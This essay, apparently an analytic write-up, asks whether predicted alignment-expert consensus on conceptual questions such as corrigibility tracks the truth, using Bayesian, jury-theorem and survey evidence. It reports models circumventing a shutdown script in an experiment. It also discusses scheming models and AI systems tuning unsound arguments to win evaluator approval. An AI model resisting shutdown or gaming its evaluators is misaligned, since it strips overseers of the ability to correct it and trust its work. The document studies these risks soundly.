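# Whether the consensus of alignment experts on conceptual questions tracks the truth

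## Why anyone would ask an AI to predict what alignment experts think

AI alignment studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and keep doing it as the systems grow more capable. In much of this work, researchers run experiments in which they train a model, change something and measure the result. But experimenters have nothing to measure for some questions, such as what a safety property ought to mean or whether an argument about machines that don't exist yet is sound. Researchers answer these by thinking and arguing, and they often disagree. One workaround is to ask an AI system that makes honest forecasts what alignment experts would conclude. Even a perfectly accurate forecast can be of little use, though, because the experts may be wrong.

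### A definition that no test confirms

Corrigibility is a good example of such a question. The informal idea comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues. As quoted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Hardly anyone in the field objects to the idea that developers should be able to switch off or repair a powerful system if it turns out to have a flaw, but researchers disagree about how to define corrigibility precisely enough to build a system that has it.

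*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) compares several versions of the problem. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. Elliott Thornley's narrower 2024 version requires an agent to shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, not to try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. Thorstad then removes the ban on causing shutdown requests, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage people to stop it.

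An experiment would not settle whether an agent that asks for its own shutdown is a good thing to have. Researchers could build agents to both specifications and watch what they did, but somebody would still have to decide which behavior was wanted. Existing experiments measure whether models obey. In one that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. A plain instruction to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. The experiment covered one task, with no serious harm at stake.

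Proof can't settle the dispute either, because it shows what follows from a definition, and the dispute is about which definition to adopt. Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates the 2015 criteria as five conditions, one of which forbids the agent to press its own shutdown button or cause anyone else to press it. The setting is a game in which a human holds an off switch and neither player sees everything. The agent maximizes a weighted sum of five utilities, α₁U₁ + … + α₅U₅, where U₁ rewards deference to the human, U₂ through U₄ cover switch access, truthfulness and low impact, and U₅ is the ordinary task reward. The weights fall steeply enough that no gain in task reward can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that in a single round every optimal policy meets all the criteria that apply to a single round. In the proof, U₁ gives the agent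 +1 for waiting for the human's decision and −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off. The theorem therefore assumes the very condition that Thorstad rejected.

Proofs can still help with such a dispute. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility in this sense and benefit to humans are logically independent. Some policies satisfy the single-round criteria but leave the human worse off on average. Anyone who assumed that a corrigible agent must be beneficial can learn from this result. But it again takes judgment to decide whether the result counts against the definition or only shows that corrigibility was never supposed to guarantee good outcomes.

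*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) comes close to choosing a definition of corrigibility that researchers can test. Its notion, "shutdown instructability", concerns only how an agent behaves and what results, so a tester needs no access to the agent's internals. But corrigibility is partly about intentions (the agent should not *attempt* to deceive), and formalizing it directly would probably require a formal account of intent. Shutdown instructability is therefore a different notion, and whether it keeps the part of corrigibility that people cared about is another question for which there is no test. A similar gap appears within one researcher's work. In *0. CAST* (2024), the introduction to a proposal about corrigibility, Max Harms describes a mathematical measure of it and concedes that the measure "almost certainly doesn't actually capture" what Harms means by the word.

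*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions of this sort conceptual and gives "Does formalization X faithfully represent intuitive concept Y?" as an example. It defines a conceptual question as one with no realistically accessible ground-truth answer and no widely accepted method for resolving it, but on which people can make progress by considering and debating arguments. The paper lists the Riemann hypothesis as non-conceptual. The hypothesis was still unproved at the time, but mathematicians agreed on what would settle it, so difficulty has little to do with whether a question is conceptual. A question is conceptual if nobody can check its proposed answers by experiment or formal proof when they have to be judged, and people can only think and argue about them.

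### Sorting research by how people check it

The clause about time comes from *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025), which sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" domains, the main question is whether a clear metric improved, such as a language model's error in predicting internet text. Normal science, which includes biology and physics, has fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was good or whether a hypothesis fits the rest of the data, but researchers keep checking their answers against data. Carlsmith also puts mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are strong. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, futurism and some political debate, people reach a view by thinking and arguing, and never get to look up the answer.

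Alignment research includes all these kinds of work. Developers can train a model to cheat less often and measure the drop. Experiments on a model's internals, or on how it generalizes from its training, look like normal science. Carlsmith's conceptual category includes attempts to formalize agency, early arguments that advanced AI might be dangerous, overall safety strategies, and proposals that nobody could test when they appeared.

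Carlsmith's class excludes some research that is conceptual in the ordinary sense. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it counts as normal science because physicists could check it through predictions and mathematics. Futurism belongs to the class because, although there is a fact about what the world will look like in 2040, nobody can use it to evaluate a forecast now.

A question can therefore stop being conceptual when a test for it appears. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate each other to help a human judge evaluate claims too hard to evaluate unaided. At first, researchers could do little with the idea except think about it. They can now run such debates on questions with known answers and count how often the judge is right. Part of the corrigibility problem has also become testable, since researchers can measure whether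 a given model obeys a shutdown request, but what "corrigibility" should mean is still a conceptual question.

It also means that the class depends on a deadline. A developer who must decide this year whether a safety argument is good enough can't use a test that arrives in ten years. Carlsmith rates the human record on conceptual research as weak, but still expects the path to safe superintelligence to require a good deal of it, and worries that human researchers are too slow and too few to do it in time. This is why there is interest in AI help. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, expect that once models can do risk-reducing work at the level of human experts, the AI-assisted output might far exceed the rest. They also point out that models are typically worse at tasks where nobody can verify the result. An AI system's answer to the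 corrigibility question might be excellent, or it might just fit the grader's biases, and the grader has no answer key to tell which.

### Claims and the people who make them

Suppose, then, that the developer instead asks a question that does have an answer. This substitution is most natural with the Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes this system, which explains the world without acting in it and has no goals. Given a question and a context, it returns a probability that an answer is true. One of its intended uses is research into how to build more capable AI safely.

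The core of that system is a Predictor, which Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, specify in more detail. For a statement y and a context x it outputs a number Q(y | x). Training pushes that number toward the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that a reasoner would assign after starting from a broad prior and updating on all the data. (Theirs is a list of requirements and arguments, with no finished system behind it.)

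Before training, a separate process labels every record as either a fact or a communication act. Direct measurements, outputs of computations and proven statements count as facts. Nearly everything else, including communicated scientific theories, counts as a communication act, which records that a named source asserted something, with the place and date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's FAQ states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, but the Predictor receives as data only the true record that the FAQ stated this in 2025. It treats the claim itself as a hypothesis, and should give it a negligible probability because it fits so badly with everything else.

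A user can therefore ask for the probability that X is true (a factual query) or the probability that A asserted X, or will assert it (a query about a communication act). Bengio and colleagues use this distinction to answer a philosophical objection. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are neither true nor false, so assigning probabilities to them seems to take a side. But people on every side of that debate accept that "A said 'torture is wrong'" is either true or false, and the Predictor can learn from the record whether or not the moral claim has a truth value. For moral claims themselves, Bengio and colleagues say that the system is not guaranteed to converge to the truth, and they limit their argument for its accuracy to claims with determinate truth values.

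The corrigibility question divides in the same way. "A good definition of corrigible lets an agent encourage its own shutdown" may or may not have a determinate truth value, depending on whether there is a fact about what makes a definition good. "Thorstad's 2026 definition lets an agent encourage its own shutdown" is true, and anyone can look it up. Most expert verdicts that a developer would want are not yet on record. But a poll would settle whether "at least 80 percent of these forty researchers, polled next March after reading both papers, will side with Thorstad", just as the weather will settle an example from Bengio and colleagues, that it rains in Montreal on January 1, 2030. If nobody holds the poll, the statement becomes one about what people would have said, which is less firm but still reasonably definite as long as the question fixes who answers, when, and after how much thought.

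A predicted verdict is an AI system's forecast of the answer that a stated group of experts gives or would give. It is attractive because people can score it. A developer can poll experts on a sample of questions, compare their answers with the forecasts, and learn how far to trust the forecasts on the remaining questions. The developer can't score the claim "X is true" in this way when X is conceptual.

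Bengio and colleagues recommend asking the Predictor factual queries rather than using the substitute, because they argue that a query about communication acts would reveal only what a human would say. Their guarantees don't settle whether factual queries do any better on conceptual questions.

### From forecast to verdict, and from verdict to truth

A developer who relies on a predicted verdict needs the prediction to match what the experts would say, and needs the experts to be likely to be right. Improving the Predictor helps only with the first condition. If most alignment researchers share a mistaken assumption, a better Predictor will reproduce the mistake more faithfully.

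Both links depend on who the experts are, and alignment has no license or examination that would decide it. A workable standard is that an alignment expert is someone who has done serious research on how to keep AI systems under control or make their goals safe, whatever their institution or school of thought. But people who meet this standard can still disagree widely. Carlsmith notes that researchers disagree about which existing alignment work is any good, and asks of the phrase "top-human-expert" alignment research, "according to who?" The field also has camps, groups of researchers who share a basic picture of the problem and reject the pictures of others. In Carlsmith's experience, some people think that conceptual work is basically the only kind that matters, and some think it's basically irrelevant. Panels drawn from those two groups would reach different verdicts on almost any research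 plan, and each might be close to unanimous. So a forecast that "experts agree" is meaningless unless it specifies the group. A developer who picks the group after seeing its members' opinions can always produce a consensus, meaning an expert verdict that a large majority of the group shares.

The group of experts can be very small. The 2025 dataset of Cooper and colleagues contains 951 expert-rated critiques of arguments. Emery Cooper rated 946 of them, and the next most active rater did 211. The 2026 version has 1,461 arguments, and Cooper rated all but 16. Matching these ratings would mainly be evidence that a model can predict Cooper's judgments, though careful ratings by one researcher may well be better than hasty ones by fifty.

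An expert verdict tracks the truth if the experts are more likely to reach it when it is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities measures how well it tracks. Suppose a panel would endorse a sound safety argument 80 percent of the time and an unsound one 20 percent of the time. The ratio is 4, so the panel's endorsement is real evidence that an argument is sound. If the panel would endorse sound and unsound arguments equally often, the ratio is 1 and its endorsement is no evidence either way, even if the panel is unanimous.

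Tracking is easy to confuse with reliability, which is the probability that an expert verdict on a given class of questions is correct. Imagine that nine out of ten proposed definitions of corrigibility are bad, and that a panel rejects every definition it sees. The panel is right 90 percent of the time, but its rejections don't track the truth, because it rejects the good definition too. A developer looking for the good one would learn nothing by asking the panel.

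Nobody can measure either quantity directly on conceptual questions, because counting correct verdicts requires known answers, and a question with a known answer is no longer conceptual. Evidence about the second link has to come from elsewhere, such as alignment claims that later became testable, or other fields in which experts took positions long before the answer was known.

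## What probability theory says about consensus and forecasts of it

Given an estimate of how reliable alignment experts are, which probability theory alone can't supply, the theory determines how much their consensus should change a belief and how much a forecast of that consensus should. It also explains why the agreement of a large majority can be little more evidence than the opinion of one of its members.

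### From a verdict to a belief

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability of 80 percent becomes odds of 4 to 1. Let H be a claim and V a verdict in its favor. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H | V) equals P(V | H)P(H)/P(V), and P(not H | V) equals P(V | not H)P(not H)/P(V). Dividing one by the other cancels P(V) and leaves

odds of H after the verdict = odds of H before it × P(V | H) / P(V | not H).

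The last fraction is the ratio that measures tracking. It is 4 for the panel that endorses 80 percent of sound safety arguments and 20 percent of unsound ones. When that panel endorses an argument, a developer who started at even odds that it was sound should move to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A developer who expects only one such argument in ten to be sound starts at odds of 1 to 9 and ends at 4 to 9, or 31 percent. Even if the developer knows the panel's endorsement rates exactly, getting a probability also requires an estimate of how often such arguments are sound.

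### From a forecast to a belief

Now replace the verdict with a forecast of it. Suppose that the experts are right with probability r on some class of yes-or-no questions, and are equally likely to err whether the true answer is yes or no. Suppose also that the forecast matches their verdict with probability q, and that its misses have nothing to do with the truth. The forecast can then be right in two ways. It can match a correct verdict, with probability qr. Or it can miss a wrong verdict and so land on the only other answer, with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). The forecast is therefore right with probability

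s = qr + (1 − q)(1 − r).

If the experts are right 60 percent of the time and the forecast matches them 95 percent of the time, s is 0.57 + 0.02 = 0.59. If the experts are right 90 percent of the time and the forecast matches them just as often, s is 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86. A developer who scores the forecasts against polls would see 95 percent agreement in both cases.

The difference is larger when measured in bits of information. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, a source that is right with probability s provides 1 + s log₂ s + (1 − s) log₂(1 − s) bits, and one bit would settle the question.

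| Experts right (r) | Forecast matches experts (q) | Forecast right (s) | Bits in the verdict | Bits in the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.029 | 0.023 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.531 | 0.416 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.531 | 0.119 |

An excellent forecast of the weaker experts supplies about a fortieth of a bit. A mediocre forecast of the better experts, wrong about their verdict one time in four, supplies five times as much. Rewriting the formula for s as 2s − 1 = (2q − 1)(2r − 1) shows why, because each factor measures an advantage over guessing and the two advantages multiply. With r at 0.6, perfecting the forecast would raise s only from 0.59 to 0.60. Finding experts who are right 70 percent of the time would raise it to 0.68 with the same forecast.

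In every row, the forecast supplies less information about the truth than the verdict does. This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. If a forecast F depends on the truth T only through the verdict V, then I(T; F) ≤ I(T; V), where I is the information that one quantity supplies about another. The philosopher Zach Barnett gives an everyday example in *Belief Dependence*. Before answering a logic problem, Chad rolls a die. He copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, when he writes the opposite. Chad is usually right if Beth is, but someone who already knows Beth's answer can learn from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Barnett compares this to a photocopy. Someone with the copy may still learn from the original, but not the other way round.

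The inequality requires that the forecast carry no information about the truth beyond what is in the verdict. An AI system's forecast might well violate this condition. To predict how experts will judge an argument, the system may check the argument, find a flaw that the experts will overlook, and shift its forecast toward rejection. This makes the forecast less accurate about the experts but brings it closer to the truth. The possible gain is small, though. If a forecast and a verdict agree 95 percent of the time, their accuracies can differ by at most 5 percentage points, because they are right or wrong together whenever they agree. With r at 0.6, the forecast would be right 65 percent of the time if it differed from the verdict only when the verdict was wrong, and 55 percent if it differed only when the verdict was correct. A developer who wants to do much better than the experts has to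 ask the system for something other than a forecast of their yes-or-no verdict.

One option is to ask for the expected split among the experts. The developer learns more from a forecast of 95 to 5 than from a bare yes or a forecast of 55 to 45. (The "surprisingly popular" method also uses the experts' predictions of one another's answers.) How much stronger the evidence is at 95 to 5 than at 55 to 45 depends on how the experts came to agree.

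### Counting heads

The usual reason for trusting a panel over its members is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem applies when each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are. In that case, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. If p is 0.6, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 percent.

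When p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If p is 0.45, a majority of 11 is right about 37 percent of the time and a majority of 101 only about 16 percent. It takes roughly a hundred scored answers to tell a person who is right 45 percent of the time from one who is right 60 percent of the time. Conceptual questions have no scored answers, so near-unanimity on a panel of 101 might be excellent evidence for the panel's verdict or fairly good evidence against it.

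The independence premise is even more doubtful. People who never communicate can still err together if the same thing influences them all, so a secret ballot doesn't guarantee independence, even though it stops voters from copying one another. *Jury Theorems* lists several such influences, including shared evidence, a shared language and concepts, shared methods, and even the heat or noise in the room. In an example from *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2013), a team of doctors has to say whether a woman is pregnant after a test has given a rare false negative. Nearly all of them will be wrong, even if each reasons well and alone.

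Dietrich and Spiekermann build this into a new theorem. They divide problems into easy ones, on which each person is right with some probability p above one half, and hard ones, on which the shared evidence is misleading and each person is right with probability 1 − p. On any given problem, people's opinions are independent. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the share of problems that are easy. If 70 percent of problems are easy and p is 0.6, one person is right 54 percent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 about 60 percent, and the majority in a group of 101 about 69 percent. No group's majority exceeds 70 percent. If only 40 percent are easy, one person is right 48 percent of the time and the majority in a group of 101 about 40 percent, so enlarging the group makes its majority less reliable.

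The shared cause behind such a ceiling can be very hard to detect. In the example with 70 percent easy problems, the correlation between whether one person is right and whether another is right is only about 0.03, so someone comparing two experts' records would probably conclude that they were independent.

The majority of a large group can be right less often than a single person, even when most problems are easy and people are further above chance on the easy ones than below it on the hard ones. Suppose 60 percent of problems are easy, and each person gets 90 percent of those right and 45 percent of the rest. A single person is then right 72 percent of the time, but the majority of a very large group is right only 60 percent of the time, because it is wrong on almost every hard problem.

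Dietrich and Spiekermann offer a reason to doubt that most problems in a field could be hard in this sense. A voter who was wrong more often than right would notice and could do better by reversing every opinion. This argument depends on feedback, so it works well for weather forecasters, but an alignment researcher who has been wrong about most conceptual questions for a decade may have had no chance to find out.

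*Jury Theorems* explains why Condorcet's two premises, that people's errors are independent and that each person is right more than half the time, are hardly ever defensible together, though each is defensible alone. If everyone has read the same misleading paper, their remaining errors may well be independent given that fact. The more of these shared circumstances one holds fixed, the more plausible independence becomes, but the more cases there are in which the circumstances mislead and each person is right less than half the time. A version of the theorem that avoids this problem keeps the claim that larger groups do better but gives up the claim that they approach certainty, because the quality of the shared evidence limits how accurate even a very large group can be.

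### Fifty experts who count for three

For numerical estimates there is a simple way to express the loss. Suppose that n experts estimate a quantity, that their errors all have variance σ², and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The average of the estimates has error variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. The average of m independent estimates would have error variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of experts,

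m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) takes this result from a 1985 paper by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler. Fifty experts with ρ = 0.3 count as 50/15.7, or about 3, independent experts. Adding more hardly helps, since the equivalent number of independent experts can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 3.3 here. The formula concerns estimates such as a temperature or a date, and applies only loosely to yes-or-no verdicts. As a rough guide to scale, a majority of three independent people who are each right 60 percent of the time is right 65 percent of the time.

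Real correlations are often higher than 0.3. Broomell and Budescu collect figures of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modeling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. When thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its page sales, the average correlation was 0.60. These figures exaggerate the problem because they compare the experts' estimates, not their errors, and two good forecasters will agree because both are close to the truth. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke 2025) avoids this by looking at where the true value fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty. Across 40 panels with 698 experts, who made 10,189 forecasts of quantities that later became known, the average correlation between experts was 0.39. At that correlation, the formula makes a panel of 17, about the average size, equivalent to a little over two independent experts.

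Cooke also checked whether agreement within a panel went with accuracy, and in general it did not. One measure of agreement was how often an expert's 90 percent ranges contained the true value when the rest of the panel's did and missed it when theirs did. By this measure, the experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to be the more accurate members of accurate panels and the less accurate members of inaccurate ones. Agreement was thus a good sign only in accurate panels, and Cooke needed the true values to identify those. These experts were forecasting measurable quantities, so their record doesn't transfer directly to conceptual questions, but it's hard to see why agreement should be more informative where nobody can check the answers.

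### When a second opinion counts

The formulas take correlation as given. For an actual group of experts, a developer has to judge it from what is known about how they formed their opinions. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how laypeople should choose between rival experts, gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers are exactly as accurate as the guru, but their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right.

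Goldman derives this from Bayes' rule. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe H. The ratio for their joint belief is

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)].

The first factor measures how much X's opinion alone supports H, and the second measures how much Y's agreement adds. If Y follows X blindly, both probabilities in the second factor are 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, as long as the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. Y's agreement adds support only if Y is more likely to join X when X is right than when X is wrong.

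Suppose X's endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 4. If Y is equally reliable and fully independent, Y's endorsement raises the combined ratio to 16. If Y is a reflector, the combined ratio stays at 4. If Y reads X's argument and then endorses the claim 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, Y's endorsement adds a factor of 1.5, and the combined ratio is 6. This last case probably resembles a research community in which people read one another's essays and mostly find them convincing.

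David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, holds that the principle behind Goldman's condition is not true in general and that the formal argument for it makes an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a more detailed challenge from Jennifer Lackey, who argued in 2013 that dependent experts can still add evidence. Suppose that Chad takes his answer from Beth, but only after checking it or satisfying himself that Beth is good at logic. Lackey argues that an onlooker who learns that Chad agrees with Beth should trust the answer more.

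Lackey is right about the checking. If Beth is right 80 percent of the time and Chad would find and correct half of her mistakes, his agreement raises the probability that the answer is correct from 80 to 89 percent. But Goldman's formula already gives this result. Its second factor is 2, because Chad goes along with every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. Goldman also says explicitly that an expert who hears another's reasons and tests them is partly independent. Barnett replies that Chad's inquiry into Beth's ability itself supplies the evidence. Someone who already knew that Chad had vetted Beth and approved would learn nothing more from seeing the copied answer, and would have the same evidence if Chad had fallen ill and missed the exam.

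Opinions can also be dependent when nobody has copied anyone. Barnett imagines that millions of people judge the sex of chicks by the way they strut, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. One person uses an equally good method based on head movements. If the millions say a chick is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, even if the millions all discovered their method separately. Barnett's general test is whether one could have predicted from the first person's conclusion that the additional people would agree. If their agreement was certain, it adds no evidence.

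This test poses a problem for anyone who relies on predicted verdicts. If a system can forecast forty researchers' answers from those of two or three, the other answers add little, unless the researchers agree because they are accurate. Reliable people often agree even when they work alone. Barnett notes that two people who are each right five times in six must reach the same answer at least two-thirds of the time. Distinguishing agreement through accuracy from agreement through shared habits requires knowing how often the experts agree on false claims, and there is no list of false claims to check for conceptual questions.

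### Looking for the best explanation of a consensus

A developer without such a list can still ask why the experts agree. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, proposes inferring that a consensus rests on knowledge when knowledge best explains it. The rival explanations are luck, a shared bias or misleading body of evidence, and agreement for reasons unrelated to the truth. As an example of the last, leading geneticists disagreed considerably about safe doses of radiation but presented a united front in a 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise take over the subject.

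Miller sets three conditions for ruling out the rivals, all of them matters of degree. The experts must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Several different lines of evidence must appear to support the conclusion. And the experts must be socially diverse.

Miller treats diversity as a separate condition because a social cause can make the evidence itself look better than it is. If several kinds of study all suggested that passive smoking is harmless, and they seemed to share no questionable assumption, the consensus would look sound until one learned that tobacco companies had funded all of them.

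Miller also thinks that Goldman undervalues large groups that divide up the work. Their members depend heavily on one another's results, yet the group may know far more than isolated individuals could. That seems correct, but Miller's argument concerns the quality of the group's conclusion, while Goldman's formula measures how much each additional endorsement adds to the evidence for it. A research community can reach a well-founded conclusion that should still count only once as evidence, however many members endorse it.

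Experts with different biases can also agree on a wrong answer, because different biases can favor the same answer. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Miller attributes the mistake's persistence to several separate causes: a prominent scientist had published an apparent refutation of the rival bacterial theory, accepted physiology made it implausible that bacteria could live in the stomach, and drug companies earned more from antacids for a chronic illness than they could from a single course of antibiotics.

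The conditions are harder to meet for a conceptual question in alignment than for ulcers. A large majority of researchers could agree that advanced AI systems should be corrigible while meaning different things by "corrigible". For example, definitions differ over whether an agent may encourage its own shutdown. Miller's first condition would then fail, because the researchers would agree only on the wording. Different lines of evidence are also scarce when the evidence consists of arguments, since two arguments often start from the same picture of what an AI system is. Miller's account gives a developer no number to put into Bayes' rule, but it suggests asking experts for their definitions and reasons as well as their verdict.

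### Evidence that fails together

Correlated errors can also distort a safety decision because it rests on many judgments at once. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who uses AI agents to do alignment research on the next model. The research feeds into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). They argue that this assessment can be badly wrong even if the agents are honest and every paper is correct within its stated uncertainty.

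In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the new model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the risk looks low, but all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. Bowkis and colleagues give no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose that each paper comes out reassuring 80 percent of the time if the model is safe and 40 percent of the time if it is scheming. Each reassuring paper then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of safety, and ten independent ones have a combined ratio of 1,024. Starting from even odds, the probability of scheming falls to 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is false, in which case each paper comes out reassuring 80 percent of the time whether or not the model is scheming. The combined ratio drops to about 10,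 and the probability of scheming is 9 percent.

The same calculation applies when a developer asks for predicted expert verdicts on ten steps of a safety argument and multiplies the resulting probabilities. If the experts share a mistaken assumption that bears on all ten steps, their verdicts will all be wrong, and so will accurate forecasts of those verdicts. The forecasts may also share errors of their own, since they come from one system.

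Bowkis and colleagues attribute such correlations to AI agents that share weights and training data, human reviewers with the same biases, and common assumptions and methods in the research. Some correlations are easy to find, as when two papers use the same technique, but groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. A developer could keep the structure simple by relying on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues mention one technique from safety engineering, drawing a network that shows which pieces of evidence depend on which, and regard the general problem as open.

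### Arguments selected for approval

So far this section has treated the experts' reliability as fixed, but Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect it to fall when AI systems write the arguments. Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to human judges, which improves the work if the judges can tell good work from bad. If their judgment is systematically flawed, the training removes only the errors they would notice. Human researchers also write to persuade their reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the pressure on AI-generated research to be stronger.

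The effect on a panel's verdict can be large. Suppose that 1 argument in 10 is sound, and that experts accept 90 percent of sound arguments and 20 percent of unsound ones. Of 100 arguments, they accept 9 sound ones and 18 unsound ones, so a third of the accepted arguments are sound. Now suppose that the unsound arguments become more persuasive, and that the experts, though just as careful as before, accept 80 percent of them and still accept 90 percent of the sound ones. They then accept 9 sound arguments and 72 unsound ones, so a ninth of the accepted arguments are sound. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance falls from 4.5 to about 1.1, which makes acceptance almost no evidence that an argument is sound.

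A system can raise an unsound argument's chance of acceptance from 20 to about 80 percent by rewriting and resubmitting it, even if the system isn't especially good at deception. If each version has an independent 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one of seven is accepted is 79 percent. Rewriting would also get nearly every sound argument accepted, but that barely helps, and only about an eighth of the accepted arguments would be sound.

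Human panels have some protection against this, because they are slow and would tire of reading repeated versions of an argument. But a system could test thousands of drafts against a forecast of the panel's verdict before any person saw one. It would then find two kinds of bad argument, those that would really persuade the experts and those that the forecaster wrongly expects to persuade them. So the developer can't assume that a match rate of 95 percent on ordinary arguments will hold for arguments picked for their high forecasts. The developer can measure the second kind of failure by showing the selected arguments to a real panel and counting how often it rejects them. That check would miss the first kind, because the panel would accept those arguments.

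## What surveys and recorded debates show about agreement among alignment researchers

Most surveys of alignment researchers ask for forecasts, such as the probability of a catastrophe, or for priorities, such as where money should go. Very few ask about conceptual questions. The best evidence of whether researchers agree on these is a handful of long written debates between leading researchers, which show what they disagree about and whether anyone changed their mind.

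People can disagree about a forecast while agreeing on every concept in it. For example, two researchers who define corrigibility the same way may give different odds that companies will build corrigible systems. Researchers may also give the same odds while meaning different things by the word.

### Forecasts and priorities

In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leading figures in AI safety and other work on threats to humanity's survival, polled their invitees. Fifty-nine allowed the organizers to publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers fell between 14 and 50 percent, and all of them fell between 5 and 95 percent.

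Some of this spread probably arises because respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10 percent and saw a significant chance of disempowerment, but thought it might not be bad. Two people with the same expectations could therefore have given quite different numbers, so even this forecast depended partly on a conceptual question.

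The respondents agreed more about timing. The organizers asked by what year there would be an even chance that AI could do more than 90 percent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2033, and the middle half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. Those who expected such AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25).

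On priorities, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources to go to the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Opinion was almost evenly balanced on whether to spend more or less on the danger that misaligned AI takes over, with a mean of −0.14 on a scale from −2 to +2. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned toward more and the rest toward less. (One reader suspected that some respondents had wanted more of everything while others had assumed a fixed budget, in which case they weren't answering the same question.)

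The same reader's more basic complaint was that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, told them to read memos by some of the people most central to it, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The reader called this an echo chamber and guessed that the cluster represented perhaps 30 percent of thinking about these risks. An organizer accepted that the guest list leaned that way, but replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

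That answer is fair about the memos, but it doesn't address the guest list, which affects every number in the survey. Another researcher named five groups that the critic's cluster leaves out, including academic machine learning researchers and the people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organizations. An attendee thought two or three of the five were decently represented. The guest list may also partly explain the narrow range of dates. In a late-2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, the middle half of the answers about full automation ran from around 2045 to some time after 2120. That survey used a different definition and is more than two years older, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the difference in who answered.

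### Who answers and who joins

A second survey shows that the result can reverse when different people are asked. CaML (Compassion Aligned Machine Learning), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, published it in September 2026. Fourteen researchers rated a set of statements privately. Visitors to the Effective Altruism Forum then cast 1,444 votes in 15 polls, 14 of them on statements the researchers had rated. One statement was that, at the margin, work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) matters more than work on x-risks (extinction and comparable disasters). On a scale from −5 to +5, the researchers' average was +1.2 and the forum's was −1.2.

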